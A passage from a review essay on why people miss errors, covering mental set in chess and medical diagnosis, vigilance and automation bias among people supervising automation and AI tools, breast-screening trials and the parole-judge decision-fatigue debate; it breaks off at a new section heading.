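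Again, nobody in the first group found the short mate and everybody in the second did. After spotting smothered mate, players in the first group said they were looking for something quicker, but they kept looking back at the smothered-mate squares and spent little time on the others. Players in the second group divided their time about equally at first, then shifted their gaze to the important squares shortly before announcing the answer (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*).

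The magazine article *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) reports that the first group, which had only five players, took an average of 37 seconds to settle on smothered mate. Experts who saw only the altered version took the same average time to find the short mate, so early stopping explains less here than in the first experiment. Experts who had already seen the original position took 78 seconds on the altered one, which suggests that the familiar idea kept distracting them after it had stopped working. One player in the first group insisted, "I would have noticed such a simple solution," when the researchers told the group that the short mate had been there all along.

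In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested 17 experts and 17 unrated club players on four positions. In each, a familiar checkmate seemed possible in one corner of the board but wasn't, and the best move was elsewhere. In one position, the familiar-looking move was still reasonably good. Eight players in each group chose it, and they kept looking at that corner throughout. The other nine experts found better moves and gradually looked away. In the other three positions, the familiar-looking move was a blunder, and all the experts and most of the club players avoided it.

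Where players look doesn't establish why they failed, since a player who has settled on a move is likely to look at it. Sheridan and Reingold also point out that players may return to a familiar area to plan how a better move would affect it. Moving one bishop provides stronger evidence, because it changed whether players found the short mate without changing their skill or removing the mate.

### Why the search feels thorough

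Bilalić and colleagues explain these results as a self-reinforcing process. A familiar feature brings an idea to mind, which directs the person's attention to whatever is relevant to it. The person therefore notices mostly evidence that fits the idea, so the idea looks better and the alternatives seem less worth considering. The search feels thorough because the person has been examining evidence.

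People also underestimate the effect in others. Twelve experts who had seen both solutions to the smothered-mate position predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one. One said no Master would miss it, but nine of the 11 Masters missed it.

The chess players weren't having lapses, since they were concentrating and could describe their reasoning aloud. But lapses and mental set can look the same in data. Researchers who fit psychometric curves treat misses of very strong signals as lapses, yet most of the practised people missed a very obvious solution, 14 − 8 = 6, while actively working on the problem. In tasks that involve reasoning, some of the misses counted as lapses may be caused by mental set.

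A shared mental set can also make people's errors dependent, even if they never speak to each other. The 11 Candidate Masters worked alone, but all of them missed the short mate, presumably because they had learned the same famous sequence. Asking another Candidate Master to check the answer would probably have helped very little.

### Early diagnoses in medicine

Doctors use the term "premature closure" for accepting a diagnosis early, with too little thought given to alternatives. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to measure it by timing people's reading. They asked 58 medical students to diagnose 12 written cases. Some cases included a distracting finding that pointed to another disease, such as past treatment for prostate cancer in a patient with liver cirrhosis.

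The students' average accuracy was 27% without a distracting finding, 17% with one at the end and 11% with one at the beginning. When it came at the beginning, they also spent 11% less time per word than they did without one. This suggests that they made up their minds early, since being undecided between two diagnoses should have slowed them down.

In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on this experiment, Norman (2026) objects that revising a diagnosis in response to a finding isn't a bias. A history of cancer makes a recurrence more likely, so a rational doctor would also move towards that diagnosis. Such revision could account for much of the fall in accuracy. Giving a finding more weight just because it came first would be a bias, but there is little evidence that the students did this. Accuracy didn't differ reliably between early and late findings, and students gave the diagnosis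 suggested by the distracting finding about equally often whether it came early or late (33% and 30%).

The reading times are suggestive but not much stronger evidence. They differed no more between early and late findings than between late findings and none, and the latter difference was not statistically reliable. Al Essa and colleagues also told the students to work as quickly as possible and said that first impressions are often correct, so they may have been following instructions.

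#### A diagnosis from another doctor

The effect was larger when the misleading idea came from a colleague. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) had medical students examine a mannequin that breathes and answers questions through a speaker. The simulated patient was having a heart attack. Depending on the version of the case, he said his family doctor had sent him in with a medical emergency, a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). The versions were otherwise identical.

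Each group had 52 students. In the group that heard only "emergency", 48 diagnosed the heart attack, as did 49 in the group that heard the correct diagnosis. Only 14 did so in the group that heard the wrong diagnosis, "embolism", although they had five minutes instead of four. Among physicians, 20 of 21 were right when no diagnosis was suggested, and 15 of 23 were right when the wrong one was suggested.

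The students asked a median of one question about the embolism's specific symptoms or risk factors, so many seem to have accepted that diagnosis without testing it. Those who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to diagnose the heart attack. But students who had listed these symptoms in a questionnaire beforehand were no more likely to ask about them, so the problem wasn't simply a lack of knowledge.

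The physicians behaved more like the chess players. Those who had heard "embolism" were more likely to order a blood test for clots and to examine the patient's legs, where such clots commonly form. Even so, 21 of the 23 either diagnosed the heart attack or ordered a full electrocardiogram, a heart test that would most likely have revealed it. Only 28 of the 52 students given the same wrong suggestion did either. The physicians' errors would therefore have done less harm than their diagnoses suggest.

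Meyer and colleagues found that physicians' error rate rose from 5% to 35% when the family doctor was wrong. They planned to test about 80 physicians but stopped at 44 after an interim analysis, and trials that stop early because of a clear effect tend to overestimate it. Some participants may also have been deferring to the family doctor rather than failing to think of alternatives. In either case, the consequence is similar for a second checker who sees the first one's conclusion.

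#### A misleading handover in anaesthesia

A recent experiment with anaesthetists did not find that a misleading patient history delayed the correct diagnosis. In *The impact of the framing effect on performance in a simulated emergency* (Ferreira, Bishop and Gopalan, 2025), 34 doctors took over the care of a simulated unconscious patient, whose oxygen level then fell because a plug of mucus had blocked the breathing tube. Half had read that the patient was previously healthy, and half that the patient had poorly controlled asthma. The researchers expected the second group to suspect bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways that is common in asthma, and to take longer to find the plug. The median time to diagnosis was 240 seconds in both groups.

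But 240 seconds was also the longest time possible, because the oxygen level began to fall two minutes into the six-minute simulation. At least half the doctors in each group therefore failed to diagnose the plug before the simulation ended, and the medians can't show whether the asthma story made things worse. Nine of the 17 doctors in the asthma group considered the correct diagnosis, compared with 12 of the 17 in the other group. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, but a substantial effect is also possible.

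The examiners noticed doctors fixating on a single diagnosis, such as bronchospasm, whichever handover they had read. Afterwards, nine doctors in the asthma group and eight in the other group named bronchospasm as their leading diagnosis. High airway pressure and a silent chest can suggest bronchospasm without a hint from a colleague, so these signs alone may have caused the fixation.

### Abandoning a plan or a rule

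Pilots can have a similar difficulty when conditions no longer suit a plan they are already carrying out. *A systematic narrative review of the involvement of executive functions* describes two studies by Causse and colleagues in which pilots had to decide whether to land in an unfavourable crosswind. About 42% wrongly continued in one study, and half did in the other.

Neither study found that logical reasoning ability predicted the right decision. In one, pilots who decided correctly had made fewer errors on a card-sorting test in which people must work out a rule and notice when it changes. This suggests that some pilots have trouble giving up a plan, though the other study didn't find a reliable link. The percentages also include pilots who may have misjudged the wind. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare these pilots with others who met the same wind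 before committing to land.

Severe sleep loss appears to make rules harder to revise. In *Feedback Blunting*, Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2015) had 26 people learn from feedback which items to respond to and which to ignore, then reversed the rule without warning. The half who had been awake for 62 hours adapted to the reversal far worse than the rested group, and their lapses of attention could not account for this. Their skin also reacted less to feedback, which may mean that being wrong mattered less to them.

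The sleep-deprived people also had trouble learning the original rule, so they may have been bad at learning from feedback in general rather than attached to an old idea. Staying awake for 62 hours is also far more extreme than working a night shift. It is less clear whether ordinary tiredness strengthens a mental set. The students in the water-jar experiment looked at fewer jars as the problems went on, but repetition rather than fatigue could explain that. The successful students didn't show the same narrowing over a similar number of problems.

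### When the first idea is worth keeping

Bilalić and colleagues describe mental set, the tendency to stick with a first idea, as the downside of a normally efficient mechanism. When familiarity gets in the way, the effect can be small. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, Ellis and Reingold (2014) asked 60 students to make five-letter words by combining a group of three letters with two of three other letters. When the group already formed a word, students took an average of 15.3 seconds to solve the puzzle instead of 13.4, with about the same accuracy. They took in the familiar word faster but found it harder to combine with other letters.

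Meyer and colleagues' results show how reliable a suggestion has to be before it improves accuracy. Suppose that a proportion q of suggested diagnoses are correct. Students who hear a suggestion will be right 0.94q + 0.27(1 − q) of the time, compared with 0.92 for students who hear none. The suggestion therefore helps only if

q > (0.92 − 0.27)/(0.94 − 0.27) = 0.97

Even if a correct suggestion had led every student to the right answer, q would still have to exceed 0.89. The threshold is this high because students did very well on this case without help. On a harder case, where they might be right 50% of the time alone, 90% with a correct suggestion and 10% with a wrong one, a suggestion would improve accuracy whenever it was right more than half the time. Suggestions can also save time, as students who heard the correct diagnosis asked a median of five questions instead of seven. Saving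 time is a weaker argument for suggestions in oversight tasks, though, because a miss there usually does far more harm than a false alarm.

Expertise gives some protection. Grand Masters resisted the familiar checkmate, and when given the wrong diagnosis, the physicians did much better than the students. Al Essa and colleagues argue that susceptibility comes from a lack of knowledge, especially of the findings that distinguish similar diseases. But in Sheridan and Reingold's experiment, experts chose the reasonable but inferior move as often as club players did.

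The quality of the first idea seems to matter as well. Experts and most club players rejected the blunders, probably because they looked a few moves ahead and saw that those moves failed. They had no such warning with the inferior but reasonable move. Supervisors often lack this warning too, because a bad command they approve may cause no visible problem until long after they have moved on.

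## Experiments with people supervising automation and AI

A person who supervises a reliable machine is prone to lapses, a strict criterion and mental set at once. Little happens between faults, so attention drifts. Faults are rare, so the supervisor learns to expect that nothing is wrong. The machine has often produced an answer before the supervisor looks at a case, and that answer can mislead them just as the family doctor's wrong diagnosis misled medical students.

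In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that giving routine work to a machine turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when it fails (recounted in Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, *Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). This problem gets worse as machines improve. A pilot who rarely flies by hand has to do so mainly when the autopilot can't handle the situation, which is probably when flying is hardest. Such a pilot might miss the fault, or notice it and not know what to do. Most experiments test only whether people notice a fault, because an experiment that lasts an hour or two can't show skills fading over years.

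### Attention that goes elsewhere

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people perform worse. In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

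After about 20 minutes, people supervising automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people supervising automation whose reliability varied. The constant reliability was high for some people and low for others. Complacency may therefore depend on how predictable a machine seems as well as on how well it works.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So they could recognise a malfunction when they looked for one, but people who were also steering and managing fuel probably missed some because they were looking elsewhere. Boredom alone doesn't explain these misses well, because watching a display with nothing else to do is duller. In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that where people direct their attention explains both complacency and automation bias.

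If complacency means moving attention from one task to another, it isn't obviously a mistake. Someone with three tasks and enough attention for two has to neglect something, and it is sensible to neglect the task that a machine already does well. Even an ideal supervisor would then miss some faults, so a low detection rate doesn't prove that someone checked too little. Proving that requires a standard for how often they should have checked, which depends on how often the machine fails, how much harm a missed fault would do and what else the person could do with the time.

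Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the tool had been doing well. One described checking less as a problem of discipline rather than awareness.

The defence works only if people know roughly how reliable the machine is and notice when that changes. Several interviewees realised they were checking too little only after something went visibly wrong. One said that finding a citation to a nonexistent article had "snapped me out of it". A run of successes on easy tasks is also weak evidence of how a machine will do on a hard one. A level of checking that suits the supervisor may not suit others, since a missed error often harms a patient or a customer.

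### Two hours with four drones

In a two-hour simulation with 131 students, tired students relied less on automation, even though accepting a suggestion takes less effort than judging a case. Each student supervised four drones, which sent back pictures. In the harder of the two main tasks, software marked the tanks it classified as hostile and recommended whether to authorise a strike, and the student had 20 seconds to confirm or change the recommendation. In the easier task, the software suggested how many green diamonds there were in a picture. Its suggestions were right 60% of the time for about half of the students and 86.7% of the time for the rest.

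The students' engagement fell steeply over the two hours (d = 1.31). With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task was fairly stable for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. The students may have made a final effort because they could see on a map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes. If so, part of the earlier decline came from unwillingness rather than inability, as in the experiments where a reward restored performance. The decline was milder with the more reliable software, and accuracy on the diamond task fell less.

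Over the session, the students confirmed fewer of the software's recommendations about tanks. A falling confirmation rate could mean that they were getting better at catching its errors, but their accuracy was falling for much of the same period. Let r be the share of recommendations that are correct and a the share of those that students confirm. On a choice with two options, a student is right either by confirming a correct recommendation or by overriding a wrong one, and it follows that

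share of decisions right + share of recommendations confirmed = 2ra + (1 − r)

The reliability r stayed about the same while both shares on the left fell, so a must have fallen too, which means the students were rejecting more correct recommendations. The researchers suggest that judging the software's advice is a separate task, and that tired students dropped it and made their own quick judgements instead.

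This experiment is evidence against the idea that fatigue always makes people defer to machines. But it doesn't test what happens when faults are rare. Even the better software got more than one in eight recommendations wrong, so participants had little reason to trust it completely.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested the effect of wrong advice. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the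 physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians offered error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because this is an average over all six cases, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the three cases that contained them, if they had no effect on the other three. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been nearer 40 points.

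However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than no advice, so the trial's result combines the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. To separate them, researchers need to know what each physician would have answered without advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with links to its sources. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Readers can use the published counts to calculate the results separately for correct and wrong AI answers.

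| | AI answer correct | AI answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Physician right alone | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right after seeing the AI's answer | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The AI's wrong answers therefore did harm, but there were far fewer of them. The table also shows that the physicians' errors were somewhat correlated with the AI's. Working alone, physicians were wrong on 27% of the questions that the AI got right and 48% of those it got wrong, so a physician checking this AI is less reliable on the questions where it needs correcting.

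The physicians also had good reason to defer to the AI. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both, and the AI's was right in 171 of them. The AI was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have been more accurate overall if they had accepted all its answers. But they would then have caught none of its errors, so total accuracy is as poor a measure of oversight here as it was for the reviewers of dangerous commands.

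The physicians also judged whether each cited source supported the AI's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

This very large difference may exaggerate how persuasive citations are, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supporting and non-supporting sources at random. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, and wrong answers that seem to have support may be more plausible even without citations.

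#### Smaller effects in pathology

Two experiments with pathologists found that wrong advice did harm less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In only 67 of 560 assessments did they change their minds about whether the figure was above 25%. They went from right to wrong in 38 of these, or 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

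The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those with good advice, so experts must have accepted wrong advice at a higher rate. Only 29 of the 67 changes were from wrong to right, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those 120 (10%) the pathologist adopted the error and did worse because of it. The dermatology figure was 35%, but it covers only decisions in which the physician had started with the right answer. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the 120 probably include cases that the pathologists would have got wrong anyway. Even so, people don't always defer to a machine, and results from one medical task may not carry over to another.

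### Physicians checking drafted messages

Many supervisors review finished work rather than a recommendation. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with replies drafted by AI. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that four of the drafts contained errors, and that the researchers checked whether the physicians removed them before sending the replies. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to address each error adequately.

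The low-prevalence effect can't explain much of this, because more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error. The physicians may not have known errors were so common, and a fluent reply may have given them little reason to look for one. The researchers measured edits, so a physician who noticed an error but thought it harmless would also count as having missed it.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This is surprising, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to look suspicious. The AI models that Fox and colleagues tested as reviewers of medical notes were much worse at noticing omissions than added or altered facts. Physicians may compare a draft with their own idea of what a reply should contain, but they can't have done so very consistently, since they missed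 most errors.

### A coding agent that made silent mistakes

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded in more detail what people do when they check an AI's work. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short programming tasks each, using a coding agent that edited the code directly. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, change it or question the agent. They also had to run automated checks before handing in the code, and were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

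In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious defect, which made the automated checks fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the checks. In one of these, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance.

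Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. (One of the 72 assigned tasks had no usable result.) After each task, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements. They gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. In the first half of the experiment, confidence averaged 4.12 when participants had left a defect in place and 4.30 when they had fixed it, so their confidence indicated almost nothing about whether the defect remained.

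Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect but not the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But the ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person. People who generally rated themselves as thorough had not spent more time checking than people who gave themselves low ratings.

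People spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the code, so it doesn't prove that longer checking leads to detection. On the tasks where they fixed the defect, people also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements from a watch reliably distinguished success from failure.

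#### Where the checking broke down

The researchers traced each task through the participant's messages, tests and edits. Their counts account for all 43 remaining defects.

| What the participant did | Defects that remained |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automated checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
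| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |

In nine out of ten tasks, participants did more than the required checks. A log of their activity would have made them look diligent, even if they had not examined all of the work. Some asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for, so they delegated the judgement as well as the programming.

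Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the last three. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They did extra checks about equally often before and after the feedback, but more of the later checks tested something relevant. They also recognised more of the defects that those later checks exposed. Participants' confidence hardly changed, even though many had just learned that code they were sure of was wrong.

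#### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether people were more careful after an obvious defect. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. One success might have been enough to restore their trust in the agent. The researchers call this result suggestive because the second group had only six people.

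People who hadn't yet met an obvious defect in that half of the experiment fixed about 39% of silent defects. If a visible failure makes people careful and the effect then wears off, detection should fall back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. A single correct task would have to make people much less careful than they were at the start, which seems unlikely.

The paper's counts also don't quite agree. It reports that participants fixed 40% of the silent defects that came after an obvious one, which would be 14 of 35, but the successes in the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing success belongs in the smaller group, that group fixed 2 of 11, and by the usual exact test a difference that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. If it belongs in the larger group, the difference is a little stronger than reported. A result that depends on one task is weak evidence, even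 though the idea behind it is plausible.

The 39% figure is specific to these six tasks, so it is less secure than the main finding that people confidently left most silent defects in place. Participants fixed the silent defect in 9 of 12 attempts at the easiest task and 1 of 12 at the hardest, where the code merged two classes when one ended exactly as the other began. A different choice of defects could have raised or lowered the overall rate substantially.

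The experiment also differed from ordinary work in ways that could make people check less or more than usual. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and would have checked more if they had mattered. But the agent's first attempt was faulty in four of the six tasks, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than a developer whose agent is nearly always right. Nobody measured fatigue over a working day, so it is unknown how the same people would check code late in the afternoon, after reviewing dozens of other pieces. Participants' bodily arousal declined during the session, but the researchers thought they were probably just getting used to the laboratory.

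### Inattention and missing skill

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that whether a person detects an AI system's errors depends partly on how detectable the errors are and partly on the person's ability to identify them. Paying more attention helps only with errors the supervisor would recognise. Most of these experiments report a single miss rate, which combines errors missed through inattention with errors missed through lack of skill.

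The flight simulator experiment is the clearest case of inattention. People who had no other tasks caught malfunctions very efficiently, so a lack of skill can't explain why people with other tasks missed them.

Among the dermatology physicians, missing knowledge was the larger problem. When the AI was wrong, they ended up with a wrong answer in 61 of 92 decisions. In 44 of these, their own first answer had also been wrong, so reading the AI's answer more carefully would probably not have been enough. In the other 17, they abandoned a correct first answer. Automation bias explains these 17 cases better than ignorance or a lapse, because the physicians had already reached the right answer and had just read and rated the AI's sources. However, some may have been guessing at first and reasonably preferred the AI's answer to a guess.

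The coding experiment contains evidence for both explanations. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This trend is what one would expect if skill matters, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The beginners were no less confident than the others. People who often gave multi-step work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did, so experience with agents doesn't seem to replace programming knowledge.

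However, participants fixed nearly twice as many silent defects once they had seen their earlier results. Nobody becomes a much better programmer in an hour, so many must have been able to find defects they missed in the first half. After the feedback, they may have tried harder, or they may have learned what kind of defect to expect, which is a modest skill in itself.

Most of the remaining defects are hard to classify. In 29 of the 43 cases, the participant never tested a specific requirement, and the record doesn't show whether they couldn't think of a good test or didn't bother to. The four people who recognised a defect but didn't repair it were clearly paying attention, so they may have lacked the skill, the time or the patience.

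Experience reduces the effect of wrong advice but does not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20%, 25% and 45% respectively when it was wrong.

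A lack of knowledge to disagree could explain why inexperienced readers did worst, but not why very experienced radiologists, who rate mammograms for a living, were wrong more than half the time. Of the last 40 suggestions, 30% were wrong, so these readers had plenty of opportunity to discover that the system was unreliable.

A simulation with about 20 radiology residents found a stronger effect of training. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an odds ratio of 0.09 for automation bias in more senior residents compared with junior ones. If junior residents showed the bias half the time, senior residents would show it about 8% of the time. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller. The residents also read written descriptions of scans rather than the scans themselves.

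Experimenters could show supervisors an item they had missed and tell them that it contains a fault, which would help to separate inattention from lack of skill. Supervisors who still couldn't find the fault would have missed it even if they had been paying full attention.

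## Records and trials from real workplaces

In most laboratory vigilance tasks, the experimenter sets the pace, the observers are volunteers and nobody is harmed when they miss something. Cancer screening differs in all three respects, so the vigilance decrement might be weaker or absent there. Testing this requires a very large number of cases because cancers are rare, and breast screening in England provides enough cases.

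### Two readers and 1.2 million women

In the United Kingdom, two readers independently examine each woman's mammograms, working through batches of about 40 women. If both readers get worse towards the end of a batch and go through it in the same order, they will tend to miss cancers in the same women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether they could reduce this overlap simply by having the second reader go through the batch in the opposite order.

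The trial ran for a year at 46 screening centres, with 360 readers. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to read it in the same order or in opposite orders. Readers could see their direction, so both went backwards in some same-order batches to keep them from guessing the group. Earlier records from eight centres had suggested that opposite orders might catch one more cancer for every 2,000 women.

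| | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 | |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled for tests | 24,681 (4.14%) | 24,894 (4.17%) | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

One cancer in 2,000 women is 0.05 percentage points, so the trial ruled out a benefit as large as the researchers had hoped for. At 30 centres, the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden a benefit. But detection was just as similar between the groups at the 16 centres whose systems prevented this. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their images read as planned, which would have diluted a large benefit without hiding it.

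Reversing the order can only help if readers get worse during a batch, and there was little sign that they did. The odds that the first reader would detect a cancer were almost the same for the fortieth woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.99, interval 0.93 to 1.05). Nobody knows how many cancers both readers missed, but cancers should be about equally common at every position in a batch, so if readers find them at a constant rate, they are probably missing a constant share.

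Readers did become less likely to recall women as a batch went on. The first reader recommended recall for 6.4% of women at the start of a batch and 4.6% at the fortieth position. A stricter criterion would explain this, but it should also lower the hit rate. Suppose that 1% of women have a detectable cancer and a reader starts out catching 80% of them. If the reader's ability to distinguish cancers from normal cases stayed the same, a shift in criterion large enough to produce the whole fall in recalls would reduce the hit rate to about 74%, so the reader would find 7% fewer cancers.

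The real shift was probably smaller. After adjusting for the women's ages and whether they had attended before, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that the odds of recall fell by only 11% over 40 cases. A criterion shift of that size would reduce the number of cancers found by about 2%, which is too small a loss for the trial to have detected. Readers may also have become better at recognising harmless features over the 40 cases. The trial is good evidence against a steep decline like those in many laboratory studies, but a slight one remains possible.

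Short sessions don't explain the result very well, because a batch takes 20 to 30 minutes and the decline in performance in laboratory studies is usually complete within 25 to 35 minutes.

#### Caseload and long shifts

The same trial allows a rough test of whether errors increase with caseload. Adding the published counts for both groups gives 1,203 cancers detected among 140,786 women whose images were in both readers' first batch of the day, and 4,945 among 580,457 women whose images were in a later batch for both readers. The detection rate was 0.85% for both sets of women, and recall rates were also close, at 4.1%.

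The order of the batches was not randomized, so the women in first and later batches may have differed. Readers examined a median of two batches a day, although one reader examined 26. Many of the "later" batches must therefore have come after less than an hour of reading, so the comparison provides little evidence about how readers perform at the end of an exhausting day.

Other workplace evidence is less reassuring. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites research in which radiologists were slower and less accurate after overnight shifts, and a review of occupational studies that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes among lifeguards and military, healthcare, nuclear and air traffic control staff.

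According to Sharpe and colleagues, the effect sizes in that review often exceeded 0.70 on a measure called partial eta squared, and they conclude that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance. That conclusion is too strong, because the measure leaves out stable differences between people and so can be high when everyone declines by a similar small amount. Sharpe and colleagues also don't separate records of ordinary work from tests that researchers gave to workers, a distinction needed to compare the laboratory with the field.

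Overnight shifts also involve sleep loss, so harm may follow one even if the performance of a reader who has slept does not decline over half an hour.

### Decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions in a row tires people and pushes them towards easier choices, such as leaving things as they are. For many supervisors the easier choice is to approve, so decision fatigue would produce misses.

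The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed eight judges' rulings over 50 days (Columbia Business School, *how extraneous factors impact judicial decisionmaking*, 2011). Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a break.

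In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) points out that the effect is suspiciously large. A drop from 65% to 5% equals a standardised difference of d = 1.96. Danziger and colleagues had cautiously suggested mental depletion as the cause, but when 23 laboratories tested depletion on 2,142 people, they found an effect of d = 0.04. Real hearings may be more draining than laboratory tasks, but it is hard to believe they are draining enough to explain the gap.

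#### The order of the cases

Decision fatigue is a convincing explanation only if the cases heard late in a session were as strong as those heard early. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and concluded that the later cases were weaker. Prisoners without lawyers usually came last in a session, and they were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline in parole approvals remained after they controlled for legal representation, but did not report whether it was still as large.

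Glöckner showed that a consistent judge could produce a similar curve just by managing time sensibly. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge who puts off any case that looks too long to finish before lunch will therefore mostly put off cases that end in parole, even without knowing how they will end. These cases then open the next session and raise its share of favourable rulings.

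In Glöckner's example, 36% of all cases end favourably. With five minutes left, 12% of the favourable cases and 46% of the unfavourable ones would fit. The share of favourable rulings among the cases that fit is then

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 0.13

These percentages correspond to case lengths with a standard deviation of about two minutes around their averages, but Danziger and colleagues reported about five. With a standard deviation of five minutes and the same bell-shaped distribution, the answer is about 0.27, so this example probably overstates the artefact. However, Glöckner got a similar curve with a more realistic, skewed distribution. Time management could plausibly explain much, though perhaps not all, of the decline.

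The rulings also can't show whether judges made more mistakes, because nobody knows which prisoners should have been released.

#### Nurses on a telephone line

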